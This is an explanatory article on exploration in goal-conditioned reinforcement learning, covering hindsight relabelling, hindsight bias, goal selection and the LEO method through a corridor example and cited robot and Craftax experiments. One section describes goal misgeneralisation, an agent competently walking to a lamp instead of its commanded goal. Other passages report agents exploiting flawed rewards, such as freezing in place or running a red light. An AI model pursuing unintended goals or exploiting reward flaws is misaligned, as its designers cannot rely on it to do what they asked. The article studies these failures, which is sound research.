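# Exploration in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning and when goal generalisation fails

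## How learning to reach goals can make an agent explore

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Usually the agent learns a single task. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a goal as input, so one trained agent can walk to many different places or push a box to many different positions. When an attempt misses its goal, the agent can still learn from it how to reach the outcome it got instead. What it learns this way may also work for goals it has never reached. If so, giving the agent a distant goal sends it into parts of the environment it has not seen, and it explores without any separate incentive to do so. Whether the agent generalises to new goals in this way depends on the environment, how the network encodes goals, and which goals the agent practised.

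### The parts of the agent

At each time step the environment is in some state $s$. For a robot arm, the state might hold the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions of the objects on the table. The agent picks an action $a$ by a rule called the policy, written $\pi$. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent gets a number, the reward $r$. An episode is one run from a starting state until success or a time limit. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

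$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Many methods also train a critic, a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the critic obeys the Bellman equation,

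$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An action is worth the reward it brings at once plus the discounted worth of the best action after it. Training moves the two sides of the equation closer together, one recorded step at a time, so the effect of a reward spreads backwards from the state where the agent earned it.

The agent trains on the recorded steps, which are stored in a replay buffer. Older and worse versions of the policy produced most of them. Learning from such data requires an off-policy algorithm, which can use actions from any source, including human demonstrations, whereas an on-policy algorithm needs actions from the current policy (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

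### Goals as an input

A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ takes a state $s$ and a goal $g$. The commanded goal is the one the policy receives during an episode. It can differ from the intended goal, which the designer ultimately wants the agent to reach, because the designer may command easier goals for practice.

The standard formal set-up comes from Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. Every goal $g$ has a test $f_g(s)$ that returns 1 if state $s$ satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. A function $m$ maps each state to a goal that the state satisfies, so that $f_{m(s)}(s) = 1$. For example, if a state is a point $(x,y)$ and goals concern only the horizontal position, then $m((x,y)) = x$. In their robot experiments, $m(s)$ was the position of the box or puck, and the test allowed a small error. The output of $m$ is the achieved goal, whether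 or not the agent was pursuing it. It is easy to define $m$ for positions, but less clear how to define it for a goal like washing the dishes, where many states satisfy the goal and one state may satisfy several goals at once. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) raise this difficulty against methods that assume such a function, in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*.

The reward usually follows directly from the test:

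$$r_g(s,a) = -\left[\, f_g(s) = 0 \,\right]$$

The reward is $-1$ for every step on which the goal is unmet and 0 once the agent meets it. (Some papers use 0 and 1 instead, which makes little difference.) A reward like this is called sparse because it is the same number almost everywhere. It is attractive because the designer doesn't need to know how to reach the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues give an example of the alternative, an earlier brick-stacking system whose cost function had five terms that its designers had to weight carefully.

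However, the agent gets no guidance before its first success. For example, an agent might start at cell 0 of a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 20 and step left or right, staying where it is if it steps into a wall. If the goal is cell 20 and an episode lasts 20 steps, an agent that acts at random succeeds only when all 20 steps go right, about once in a million episodes. With 30 steps, it succeeds about once in 4,000. Until the agent succeeds, every reward in the buffer is $-1$, and a critic that outputs $-1/(1-\gamma)$ for every state and action satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. This critic assigns left and right the same value, so it gives the policy no signal to move right.

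A corridor is an easy case, because a little more time helps a lot. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe a harder one, in which the state is a string of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a random string. At $n = 40$ there are about a trillion states. A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the task only up to 13 bits. They argue that the usual bonuses for visiting novel states would not help, since the agent already visits plenty of different states and there are too many to explore. Random action also leads to what Murphy calls "dithering", in which the agent keeps changing direction, so many of its steps cancel out.

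### From many goals to one network

Learning many goals together is older than deep learning. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm for goals that change over time and reported good transfer of knowledge between them. The algorithm kept a table of values and could use each step the agent took to update the entries for every goal. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the separate value functions with one network, $V(s,g;\theta)$, with weights $\theta$. This matters for exploration because the network takes the goal as an input and outputs a value that may be accurate even for a goal that never occurred in training, while a table has no useful values for a goal until that goal's entries have been updated.

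Most of the methods in this field share a loop of four steps, which Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, set out explicitly:

1. Select a goal. A rule called the goal selector picks the commanded goal for the episode, usually from the goals the agent has already achieved.
2. Act. The agent follows the policy for that goal and puts the resulting trajectory in the replay buffer. In DISCOVER, an agent that reaches the goal early spends the rest of the episode acting at random.
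3. Relabel. The algorithm draws stored steps and replaces the commanded goal with another one, typically a goal the agent achieved later in the same episode, and recomputes the reward. This is hindsight experience replay.
4. Update. An off-policy algorithm trains the policy and the critic on the relabelled steps, and the loop starts again.

Relabelling is valid because the commanded goal affects only which actions the agent chooses, not how the environment responds to them. In an example from Matthews and colleagues, a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist is also a successful walk to the dentist. But a policy commanded to go to the dentist might have acted differently along the way, so the relabelled data come from a different policy than the one being trained. The fourth step therefore needs an off-policy algorithm.

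### A corridor, straight and then bent

Suppose that after some episodes the agent in the corridor has reached cells 0 to 6 and has learned to move reliably between any two of them. Its network receives the agent's cell and the goal cell as two numbers. A simple rule that fits everything in the buffer is to go right if the goal number is larger than the current one and left if it is smaller. No training example involved goal 20, but a network that has learned something like this rule will output "right" for that goal too. If it is given goal 20, the agent walks to cell 6 and then steps into cell 7.

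From there on both inputs are unfamiliar, and the policy may well break down. Suppose it breaks down at cell 9. The buffer now contains cells 7, 8 and 9, and relabelling turns them into practised goals, so the next attempt starts from a policy that is competent as far as 9. The policy therefore only has to extrapolate correctly a few cells beyond what the agent knows on each attempt, rather than all the way to 20 at once.

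The loop can push the edge outwards in a second way. A goal selector that picks only from achieved goals would never command 20 at this stage, but it might command 6. The agent would then start its random steps from cell 6 instead of cell 0, with an even chance of reaching cell 7 on the first step. This method relies much less on the network, but it extends the edge only as far as random steps can take the agent in the rest of the episode.

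Schaul and colleagues tested a real network on a problem much like the corridor, in a grid of four rooms. They trained the network on goals in three rooms and tested it on goals in the fourth. On a scale where random action scores 0% and optimal behaviour 100%, its policy scored 24% (±8), well above chance but far from competent. The test was also easier than the corridor in two ways. The experimenters gave the network the true values to learn from, and it had already seen the fourth room's cells as states, though never as goals. The network did better when the training goals were a random half of the cells in a single room, which is an easier problem than reaching goals in a new room because each test goal has training goals near it.

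Generalisation also depends on how the goal is encoded. "Go right" carries over to cell 20 only because the goal is given as a number, and 20 is greater than 6 just as 6 is greater than 5. If each goal had its own on-off input instead, the input for cell 20 would never have been on during training, and the network's output for that goal would be more or less arbitrary.

In a changed version of the building, a wall stands between cells 6 and 7, and a passage opens at the left end, next to cell 0. The passage runs five cells further left, turns up, comes back over the top of the corridor and drops down into cell 7. Cell 20 is in the same place and the agent can still reach it, but only by going left first. The agent has practised the same seven goals as before, and the same simple rule fits them. When the agent is told to reach cell 20, its policy keeps outputting "right", so it moves to cell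 6 and stays against the wall until the episode ends.

The loop does not correct this by itself. The failed episode adds only cells 0 to 6 to the buffer, so relabelling produces goals the agent has already mastered, and further training reinforces a rule that is correct for all of them. DISCOVER's random phase never begins, because it starts only once the agent achieves the commanded goal. Random noise does not help much either. If one action in ten is chosen at random from four directions, the chance of five random steps left in a row is about one in a hundred million, and after each shorter excursion the policy sends the agent back to the right. The theoretical guarantee given by Diaz-Bone and colleagues depends on a related assumption, that experience of getting from the start to a practised goal also teaches the agent something about getting from there to the target. They note that an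 agent unable to generalise like this may never reach the target.

Pursuing a goal can also lead to exploration without extrapolation by a network. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a method that gives the agent a single distant goal from the first episode. The agent heads for states whose learned representations resemble the goal's. States on failed paths gradually lose that resemblance, so the agent stops heading for them. The effect survived when the researchers replaced the neural network with a lookup table of vectors, so generalisation by the network helps in that method but is not the main cause. Such an agent might in principle get off the wall in the bent corridor, because cells 0 to 6 would lose their resemblance to the goal while the passage kept its own.

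### Three failures that look alike

In the bent corridor two things have gone wrong at once, and it pays to keep them apart.

One failure is that the policy does not carry over to the new goal, which affects what the agent does when someone commands goal 20. This is a failure of goal generalisation (applying behaviour learnt for some goals or settings to others).

The other failure is that a region stays unvisited, which is a problem with the data. Either failure can occur alone. In the straight corridor, if the selector only commands cells 0 to 3, the far end may stay unvisited for a very long time, even though the policy would have gone there on command. An agent that wanders at random for long enough will visit all 21 cells, but it may still have no policy that reaches cell 20 when commanded. The first agent needs different commands, and the second needs training on the data it has already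 collected.

In a third kind of failure, the agent competently pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a lamp always stands on the commanded cell during training. The agent can succeed either by reading the goal or by ignoring it and walking to the lamp, and both earn the same rewards. Later, someone commands cell 20 while the lamp stands on cell 12, and the agent walks straight to 12 and stops. This is goal misgeneralisation, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) defines as competent behaviour toward an unintended goal on inputs outside the training distribution.

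Success rate can't distinguish this case from the first failure, because the agent failed to reach its goal of cell 20 in both. A small change to the environment can distinguish them. If we remove the wall, the agent at cell 6 continues toward cell 20, whereas the other agent follows the lamp if we move it.

### Three quantities

The first failure calls for a measure of how well a given policy reaches a given goal. The successor value is the expected discounted occurrence of goal $g$ when the agent starts from state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$:

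$$V^{\pi}(s, g) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,j}\, P_j(g)$$

Here $P_j(g)$ is the probability that the agent is at the goal $j$ steps after the start. If the episode continues after the agent arrives, an agent that sits on the goal keeps collecting, and the sum can grow as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. If reaching the goal ends the episode, only the first arrival counts. As Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, show, the formula then reduces to

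$$V^{\pi}(s, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\gamma^{\tau_g}\right]$$

where $\tau_g$ is the number of steps until the agent first reaches $g$, and the term is 0 if it never does. The result lies between 0 and 1 and works as a discounted score of reachability. In the straight corridor with $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that always goes right has a successor value of $0.99^{20}$, about 0.82, from cell 0 to cell 20. Random action with no time limit has about 0.11.

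A high value also guarantees a minimum probability of reaching the goal soon. Yang and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching $g$ within $n$ steps is at least $V^{\pi}(s,g) - \gamma^{n+1}$. For the policy that always goes right and $n = 100$, this gives about 0.46. The true probability is 1, so the bound is loose here.

In the bent corridor, the learned policy's successor value for cell 20 is 0, but cell 20 is a reachable goal, meaning that some policy gets there from the start in bounded expected time. A value of 0 for one policy therefore does not prove that a goal is unreachable. In practice, the true value is unknown and the agent uses a network's estimate. An estimate trained on cells 0 to 6 can extrapolate just as the policy did, and so remain high for cell 20 while the agent is at the wall.

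For the second failure the usual measures count visits. Divide the goal space into $N$ cells, let $n_i$ be the number of visits to cell $i$, and let $p_i$ be that cell's share of all visits. Coverage is the fraction of cells with at least one visit, and visit entropy measures how evenly the visits are spread:

$$C = \frac{\left|\{\, i : n_i > 0 \,\}\right|}{N} \qquad\qquad H = -\frac{1}{\ln N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i$$

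Empty cells contribute nothing to the sum. Dividing by $\ln N$ scales the entropy so that 1 means the visits were spread evenly over all the cells and 0 means they all fell in one cell.

Coverage and normalised entropy can rank two agents in opposite orders. If an agent visits the four cells of an environment 97, 1, 1 and 1 times, its coverage is 1 because it has visited every cell. Its entropy is $-0.97 \ln 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01 \ln 0.01$, about 0.168, and dividing by $\ln 4$, about 1.386, gives a normalised entropy of 0.12. The agent that has spread its visits evenly over cells 0 to 6 of the 21-cell corridor has a coverage of only a third, but its normalised entropy is $\ln 7 / \ln 21$, about 0.64.

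Yang and colleagues found the same disagreement in their experiments. Their gridworlds included isolated rooms, one-way traps and a narrow passage near the start. Every method they compared, including random action, reached full coverage, and only the entropy differed between methods. Neither measure would detect the agent that walks to the lamp, since an agent can visit every cell equally often and still go to the wrong one when given a goal.

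## Relabelling experience with the goals it achieved

An agent that heads for cell 20 of the straight corridor and breaks down at cell 9 has failed, but its record shows how to reach cell 9. Hindsight experience replay (HER) turns such records into training data. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare it to learning from a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have been good if the net had been further to the right.

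### The algorithm

HER performs the relabelling step of the training loop. When an episode ends, the algorithm computes the reward of each recorded step under the original goal $g$ and stores the step with $g$ attached. It then picks one or more substitute goals, usually from those the agent achieved during the episode. For each substitute $g'$, it recomputes the reward and stores another copy of the step with $g'$ in place of $g$. The critic and the policy train on random batches that mix original and relabelled steps.

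The episode achieved the substitute goal, so at least one relabelled copy has a reward other than $-1$, which the critic can propagate back to earlier steps.

In the bit-flipping problem, ordinary deep Q-learning solved strings of up to 13 bits, while the same algorithm with relabelling solved strings of up to 50 bits. There are about $10^{15}$ strings of 50 bits, so nearly every goal in the test at that length was new to the network. The agent could only have reached these goals by generalising from the strings it happened to produce.

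### Which achieved goal to use

The designer has to choose a rule for picking substitute goals. Suppose an agent told to reach cell 20 visits cells 2, 3, 4, 5 and then 4 again. The "final" rule uses the goal achieved in the last state of the episode, which is cell 4. The "future" rule picks at random from the states after the step being relabelled, so for the step from cell 3 to cell 4 it picks cell 4 or 5. The "episode" rule picks at random from the whole episode, so it could also pick cell 2 or 3.

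| Step | "final" | "future" | "episode" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 4 | 3, 4 or 5 | 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
| 3 to 4 | 4 | 4 or 5 | 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
| 4 to 5 | 4 | 4 or 5 | 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
| 5 to 4 | 4 | 4 | 2, 3, 4 or 5 |

Under "final", the agent has no copy from which to learn to reach cell 5, the furthest cell it visited. Under "future", cell 5 can replace the original goal for the first three steps, and every relabelled step is on a path that went on to reach its new goal. The "episode" rule can assign goal 2 to the step from 4 to 5. That copy earns $-1$, and because the agent never returned to cell 2, the critic can estimate the step's value only from what it has learned in other episodes.

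Andrychowicz and colleagues compared these rules on three robot-arm tasks, along with a "random" rule that draws from everything the agent has seen in training. They varied $k$, the number of relabelled copies for each copy with the original goal. On the two easier tasks, every rule except "random" came close to perfect success at any $k$. On the hardest task, only "future" did, and it worked best with $k$ at 4 or 8. Larger values made performance worse because too few copies in the buffer had the original goal.

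Relabelling also produces an implicit curriculum. An untrained agent achieves only easy goals, so it practises these first. As the policy improves, its episodes end in places that are harder to reach, so the substitute goals become harder too. Nobody has to rank the goals by difficulty or control where the episodes start.

The substitute goal can be a position, a sentence that describes what happened, or a whole task. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, 2021) applied relabelling to agents that never receive the goal and must work it out from a few attempts. Such an agent infers its task from a batch of experience, so every step in the batch has to be labelled with the same substitute task. Giving each step its own, as HER does, would train the agent on batches that mix tasks, which it would never encounter in practice.

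### The robot-arm tests

The tests that made the method well known used a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In three separate tasks, the arm had to push a box to a point on the table, hit a puck so that it slid to a point out of reach and stopped there, and pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. An attempt counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the goal, or 20 cm for sliding. The learning algorithm was DDPG, an off-policy method that trains a critic together with a policy for continuous movements.

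Without relabelling, DDPG solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states led to some progress on the sliding task but none on the other two. With relabelling, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. Relabelling also helped when only one goal mattered, though the agent still learned faster if it practised on many goals.

The researchers also tried rewarding the agent for moving the object closer to the goal. The agent failed to solve any task with any version of this reward they tried, with or without relabelling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box at all, because pushing it in the wrong direction gave a lower reward than doing nothing.

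On a physical arm, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials. After retraining with random errors in the observed positions, it succeeded in all five.

The pick-and-place result, however, relied on starting half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) tested HER without this aid, and it failed every time. Andrychowicz and colleagues report that they later succeeded without the aid by placing some goals on the table and some in the air.

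### Goals that no episode has achieved

The trouble with grasping comes from a general limit of relabelling, which can teach the agent to reach only goals that some episode has already achieved. Reaching any other goal depends on the network generalising or on chance.

The clearest case where relabelling doesn't help is an episode in which the arm never touches the box. The achieved goal in these tasks is the box's position, so it stays the same at every step. All three rules in the table therefore substitute the same goal, the box's existing position, and the reward under that goal is 0 at every step, whatever the arm did. The critic correctly learns that every action is equally good for leaving the box where it is, which gives the policy no reason to reach for the box.

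The first contact therefore has to come from random movement. Andrychowicz and colleagues made contact likely by placing the box within a 30 cm square centred under the gripper. They also drew the pushing goals from the same square, so some goals were close to where the box began. Lifting is harder to discover by accident. As long as the arm only pushes the box, every achieved position is on the table, so no substitute goal is in the air.

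Lyu and Sato (2024), in *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments*, make the same criticism of HER and add that the chance of reaching a goal by luck falls exponentially with its distance. Their method also stores each step in reverse, so a step from cell 3 to cell 4 becomes a step from 4 to 3 as well. This gives the agent more practice in mazes where every move can be undone, the kind they tested. But a reversed path covers the same cells as the original, so here too the agent must reach new cells some other way.

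Ren, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation*, changed the commanded goals instead. They made the pushing task harder by starting the box along one line and placing all the goals along another, 30 cm away. With ordinary HER, the substitute goals stayed near the starting line for many rounds of training. Their method commands achieved goals that the agent can already reach and that lie closer to the intended goals.

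The method rests on an explicit assumption about goal generalisation, namely that a policy's value changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two tasks, where a task is a start paired with a goal. From this they derive a lower bound:

$$V_{\text{intended}} \;\ge\; V_{\text{practice}} - L\,D$$

Here the two values are the policy's averages over the intended tasks and over the tasks the agent practises, and $D$ is the average distance between the two collections when we pair up their tasks in the best possible way. An agent that does well on practice tasks close to the intended ones must therefore do reasonably well on the intended ones too. Leaving aside differences between starting positions, the method looks for the achieved goal $g'$ with the lowest score

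$$\lVert g - g' \rVert - \tfrac{1}{L} V^{\pi}(s_0, g')$$

where $g$ is the intended goal and $s_0$ the start.

Suppose an agent in the corridor walks reliably from cell 0 to cell 6 and has reached cell 7 once by accident. Let $L$ be 5 and ignore discounting for cell 6. Five steps at $-1$ and a sixth at 0 give cell 6 a value of $-5$ and a score of $14 + 1 = 15$. If the critic gives cell 7 a value of $-50$ because the policy hardly ever gets there, its score is $13 + 10 = 23$. Cell 6 has the lower score, so the agent practises it first and moves on to cell 7 once the policy can reach it reliably.

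The method clearly beat HER on four of eight robot tasks and did about as well on the other four, which Ren and colleagues describe as either too simple or too difficult. But its distance measure can mislead it. In the bent corridor, cell 6 is the achieved goal nearest to cell 20 in a straight line, so the method would keep sending the agent to the wall. Ren and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they put a fixed block between the box and its goals. The agent learned much faster when they replaced straight-line distance with the length of a path around the block, but they had to build that measure by hand from the layout.

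*GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a more recent method, leaves the commanded goals unchanged and draws on the policy's actions for goals the agent has visited. It adds two terms to the training of the policy. The first, self-imitation, makes the recorded action more likely under the relabelled goal, but provides no training signal for goals the agent has never reached. The second, hindsight goal regularization, takes several goals visited along a trajectory and computes the action probabilities that a slightly older copy of the policy gives for each. It then pulls the policy for the commanded goal towards the average of those probabilities.

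An action that leads to a visited goal may be a useful first move if the commanded goal can be reached from there. This reasoning depends on an assumption called uniform reachability, which requires that all states satisfying the same goal can reach one another and are about equally well placed for reaching other goals. That is plausible for a robot standing at the same spot with its legs in different positions. It fails if the goal records only the robot's position and the robot has a key in one state but not in the other.

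In tests on simulated robots, the full method pushed a box to its goal in 60.5% of attempts, against 10.2% for DDPG with HER and 9.4% for HER with SAC, the algorithm it builds on. For picking up a box, the figures were 35.4%, 15.3% and 10.8%. HER's pushing was near-perfect in the original 2017 experiments, but agents there had more experience. An epoch was 800 whole episodes, compared with 2,000 steps in the newer learning curves. The newer tests compare how quickly the methods learn from little data. Tests with one term removed showed that borrowed actions mattered more than self-imitation. In an L-shaped maze, only the full method's episodes ended in the far corner where the intended goals lay.

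The borrowed actions sometimes point the wrong way. At cell 6 of the corridor, all the other visited cells lie to the left, so the average favours going left. This could help get the agent off the wall in the bent corridor, but in the straight one it pulls the agent away from the unexplored end, and the critic has to outweigh that pull.

### Why relabelling overrates risky actions

So far each action has had a predictable result. When results are partly random, relabelling introduces an error of its own, called hindsight bias.

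Suppose that action A reaches goal $g$ half the time and action B a tenth of the time, and that the agent tries each action 100 times. Relabelling attaches $g$ to the 50 attempts with A and the 10 with B that reached it, and labels the failures with the other goals they achieved. Among the copies relabelled with $g$, both actions therefore succeed every time. A has five times as many of these copies, but the critic estimates the average result of each action separately, so both look certain to reach $g$. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this a survivorship bias.

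The copies that keep the original goal soften the error. If the agent was pursuing $g$ in every attempt, a success leaves $k+1$ copies with goal $g$ in the buffer and a failure leaves one. An action whose true chance of success is $p$ then appears to have the chance

$$\hat{p} = \frac{(k+1)\,p}{1 + k\,p}$$

With $k = 4$, action A appears to succeed 83% of the time and action B 36%. A still ranks above B, but relabelling can make a risky action rank above a better, safe one. Suppose a shortcut reaches the goal a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves the agent stuck, while a detour always works but takes five steps longer. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 at the goal, an immediate success is worth 1, the shortcut 0.25 and the detour $0.9^5$, about 0.59. Relabelling raises the shortcut's estimated value to 0.625 and leaves the detour's unchanged, so the agent takes the shortcut. If the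 agent was mostly pursuing other goals when it gathered the data, nearly all the copies with goal $g$ come from successes and the error is even larger.

Schramm and colleagues derive the bias in general. In simplified notation, once we know that a relabelled copy carries the goal $g$, the distribution of the next state $s'$ is

$$P(s' \mid s, a, g) = \frac{P(g \mid s')}{P(g \mid s, a)}\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

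$P(g \mid s')$ is the probability that the algorithm will pick $g$ as the substitute when the episode continues from $s'$. The full version also depends on the goal the agent was pursuing and the number of steps left. For action A, $P(g \mid s') = 1$ when the next state is the goal, and $P(g \mid s, a) = 0.5$, so the ratio is 2, which raises the true probability of 0.5 to 1. For action B the ratio is 10, which raises 0.1 to 1. In a deterministic environment only one next state is possible, so the ratio is 1 and the bias disappears.

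The obvious correction would be to weight each copy by the inverse of the ratio. This fails because no weight can restore the failures, which are missing from the copies with goal $g$. Schramm and colleagues therefore draw a fraction $\alpha$ of the substitute goals uniformly from all possible goals, regardless of what happened in the episode, and weight every copy by

$$W = \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{\alpha\, P(g \mid s, a) + (1-\alpha)\, P(g \mid s')}$$

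For action A with $\alpha = 0.5$, the mixture contains 75% successes and 25% failures. Weighting each success by two thirds and each failure by 2 makes both shares 0.5, which is correct.

These probabilities are unknown, so a second output of the critic network has to learn them. Large weights also make training unstable. The researchers got the best performance when they limited the weights to between roughly 0.77 and 1.3, which leaves part of the bias in place. Each update needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations as in HER.

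The tests show how the bias affects behaviour. In an environment from earlier work by Blier and Ollivier, the agent can walk to its goal or use a "freeze" action, which moves it to a random place and holds it there for the rest of the episode. Wherever it lands counts as an achieved goal, so freezing appears to reach any goal in one step. HER learned to freeze every time, while the corrected method learned to walk. At a simulated traffic light, HER ran the red light and the corrected method waited. When a robot threw a ball in a wind that blew half the time, HER succeeded in 55% of attempts and the corrected method in 75%. The two did equally well on the standard arm tasks, which are deterministic. In a trial on a physical wheeled robot with an obstacle blocking the short route, HER reached 4 of 10 goals and the corrected method reached 6, but ten attempts are too few to show much.

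Earlier corrections were less complete. According to Schramm and colleagues, ARCHER gives relabelled and original copies different fixed weights, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. BHER computes weights by assuming that the next state is independent of the substitute goal, which is false when the substitute comes from the states that followed. Blier and Ollivier avoided the bias by giving up relabelling, but their estimates varied so much that learning suffered.

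Imitating relabelled actions carries the same risk, since a recorded action may have reached its goal by luck. When Lei and colleagues added random noise to the arm's movements, performance dropped most for methods based purely on self-imitation. Their own method was the most robust, although it does not correct for hindsight bias.

### A different bias from looking several steps ahead

The usual update uses one recorded reward and then the critic's estimate, which assumes the agent follows the current policy from then on. To spread rewards faster, some methods add up several recorded rewards before using the critic's estimate. This introduces an error because the extra rewards depend on recorded actions that the current policy might not take. The error is easy to confuse with hindsight bias, but it occurs even when nothing is random.

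An early episode in the corridor might wander from cell 5 to 6, back through 5 to 4, and only then to 7. The algorithm relabels it with goal 7. The current policy would go straight there, so the step from 5 to 6 has a value of $-1$, ignoring discounting and assuming that arriving ends the episode. A three-step target adds the three recorded rewards, which total $-3$, to the value of going from cell 4 to cell 7, which is $-2$, giving $-5$. This error makes a good action look bad, unlike hindsight bias, which makes risky actions look safe.

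In *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Chen (2023) studied this error in deterministic environments so that hindsight bias could not interfere. They split it into shooting bias, which builds up on the way to the goal, and shifting bias, which builds up at the goal. Shifting bias arises because the agent has to stay at the goal in their tasks, and errors in the value of staying there spread back to all the states before it.

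They also point out that the bias can be useful. If an old episode happened to contain a better route than the current policy knows, the multi-step target is higher than the one-step target, and the value estimates reflect the better route sooner. Their method therefore favours higher targets, and it learned reliably with targets of up to ten steps. But if outcomes are random, a high target may only reflect good luck, so the approach does not carry over directly to the risky environments above.

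### Dead ends

A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal, such as the bottom of a pit. Dead ends are common in planning problems. Relabelling handles them badly even when the environment is deterministic.

Suppose an agent pursuing goal $g$ falls into a pit on step 10 of a 50-step episode and stays there, so that its achieved goal from then on is the pit. Under the "future" rule, the pit makes up about four in five of the substitute goals for the first step, and all of them for the step over the edge. These relabelled copies are accurate and train the agent to reach the pit, but they contain no information about whether falling in makes $g$ harder to reach.

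For the agent to avoid the pit on the way to $g$, the critic has to give the step over the edge a low value under goal $g$. Only the copies of that step that keep $g$ as their goal can teach this, and they make up one in five when $k = 4$. Even these don't help until some other episode has reached $g$, because until then every step under $g$ has a reward of $-1$, and falling into the pit looks no worse than walking around it. If the agent was pursuing a different goal when it fell, the buffer holds no copy of the fall under $g$, and the critic has to generalise from other goals.

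### Training on every goal at once

Hindsight bias and the trouble with dead ends both arise because the outcome of an episode determines which goals its steps are used for. Training the critic on every step for every goal would prevent this. All 100 attempts with action A would count towards $g$, 50 as successes and 50 as failures, and the fall into the pit would count as a step towards the pit and as a failure for every other goal. Kaelbling's table of values worked this way in 1993, but a neural network that takes the goal as an input needs a separate pass for each goal.

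Matthews and colleagues avoid this extra computation with a method called LEO ("Learning Everything all at Once"). Their network takes only the state as input and outputs a value for each combination of goal and action, so a single pass updates its estimates for every goal. To pursue a goal, the agent takes the action with the highest value for that goal. With 512 goals, LEO trained 34% slower than ordinary training on one goal per step. Relabelling every step with all 512 goals was 264 times slower than LEO.

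They tested it in Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world every episode and shows the player only part of the map. No state ever recurs exactly, so states make poor goals. The 512 goals are instead conditions such as holding five pieces of wood, standing next to a cow, owning a stone pickaxe or reaching a certain level of the dungeon. A state usually satisfies several of these at once. A simpler version of the game has 136 goals. In the main tests, the researchers gave the agent only goals that had already occurred at least once.

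In the simpler game, LEO did worse than the same learning algorithm with HER, and an agent that learned only from its commanded goals also did well. In the full game, agents that learned only from commanded goals did poorly, HER did slightly better, and LEO did much better than either. Most episodes never reached their commanded goal, but LEO could still learn from them. In another test, the researchers drew the commanded goals from the whole list, including goals that had never occurred. Every method then did much worse in the full game, but LEO's lead grew.

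LEO nevertheless did worse than the other methods on many of the easy goals. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to the network's design. An ordinary goal-conditioned network takes the goal as an input, so it can use all its computation for that goal. LEO's network computes outputs for 512 goals in every pass, although the agent uses only one, so each output is less accurate.

The remedy, Dual LEO, trains both kinds of network on the same experience. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted sum of the two sets of values, with a weight of 0.3 on LEO. Suppose the agent has sometimes picked up coal by accident but never when commanded to. The ordinary network's values for coal are still near zero, so LEO's rough values determine what the agent does, and it sometimes succeeds. The ordinary network learns from those successes, and as its values grow, they come to dominate the sum.

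The LEO part of Dual LEO learned to collect coal early but never did it well. The ordinary network learned later and did it better, although without LEO it had never learned the task at all. Another version of Dual LEO, which trains a separate policy to imitate LEO's choices, had the best results in both games.

The evidence is weaker outside Craftax. LEO's network needs a fixed list of goals, so the researchers had to divide the maze floor into a grid before using LEO to steer a simulated four-legged robot. LEO did best in the smaller maze and roughly tied with HER in the larger one. A goal space with many dimensions would need far too many grid cells.

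LEO also cannot teach the agent to reach a goal that has never occurred. After a billion steps in the full game, the weighted version of Dual LEO was tested on specific goals. It made a stone pickaxe in 87% of attempts and reached the first dungeon level below the surface in 20%. Its success rate for every deeper level was zero to two decimal places.

LEO may even make extrapolation harder. In the corridor, its outputs for cells 10 to 20 would have been trained only on failures, and nothing in the design links them to the outputs for cells 5 and 6. An ordinary network that takes the goal as a number can apply the "go right" it learned for cells 5 and 6 to cell 20. Dual LEO also contains a network that takes the goal as an input, so it may keep some of this ability.

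A large set of goals can still help the agent explore by giving it intermediate goals to pursue. When Matthews and colleagues trained agents on random subsets of the 512 goals, agents that learned only from commanded goals got worse on most goals as the set grew, but better at making a stone pickaxe, a goal of medium difficulty. The researchers attribute this improvement to the extra intermediate goals in a larger set, because commanding those goals brings the agent to states from which it can make the pickaxe.

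## Choosing which goals to command

With relabelling, the agent learns only about goals that its episodes achieve, so what it learns depends on which goals the selector commands. Goals it has mastered keep the agent in familiar states, and a goal far beyond its ability may do the same, as in the bent corridor. Useful practice goals lie between these extremes, and researchers have tried several ways of finding them.

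Suppose the replay buffer holds 100 visits to four goals:

| Goal | Visits | Successor value from the current start |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.9 |
| B | 30 | 0.7 |
| C | 9 | 0.5 |
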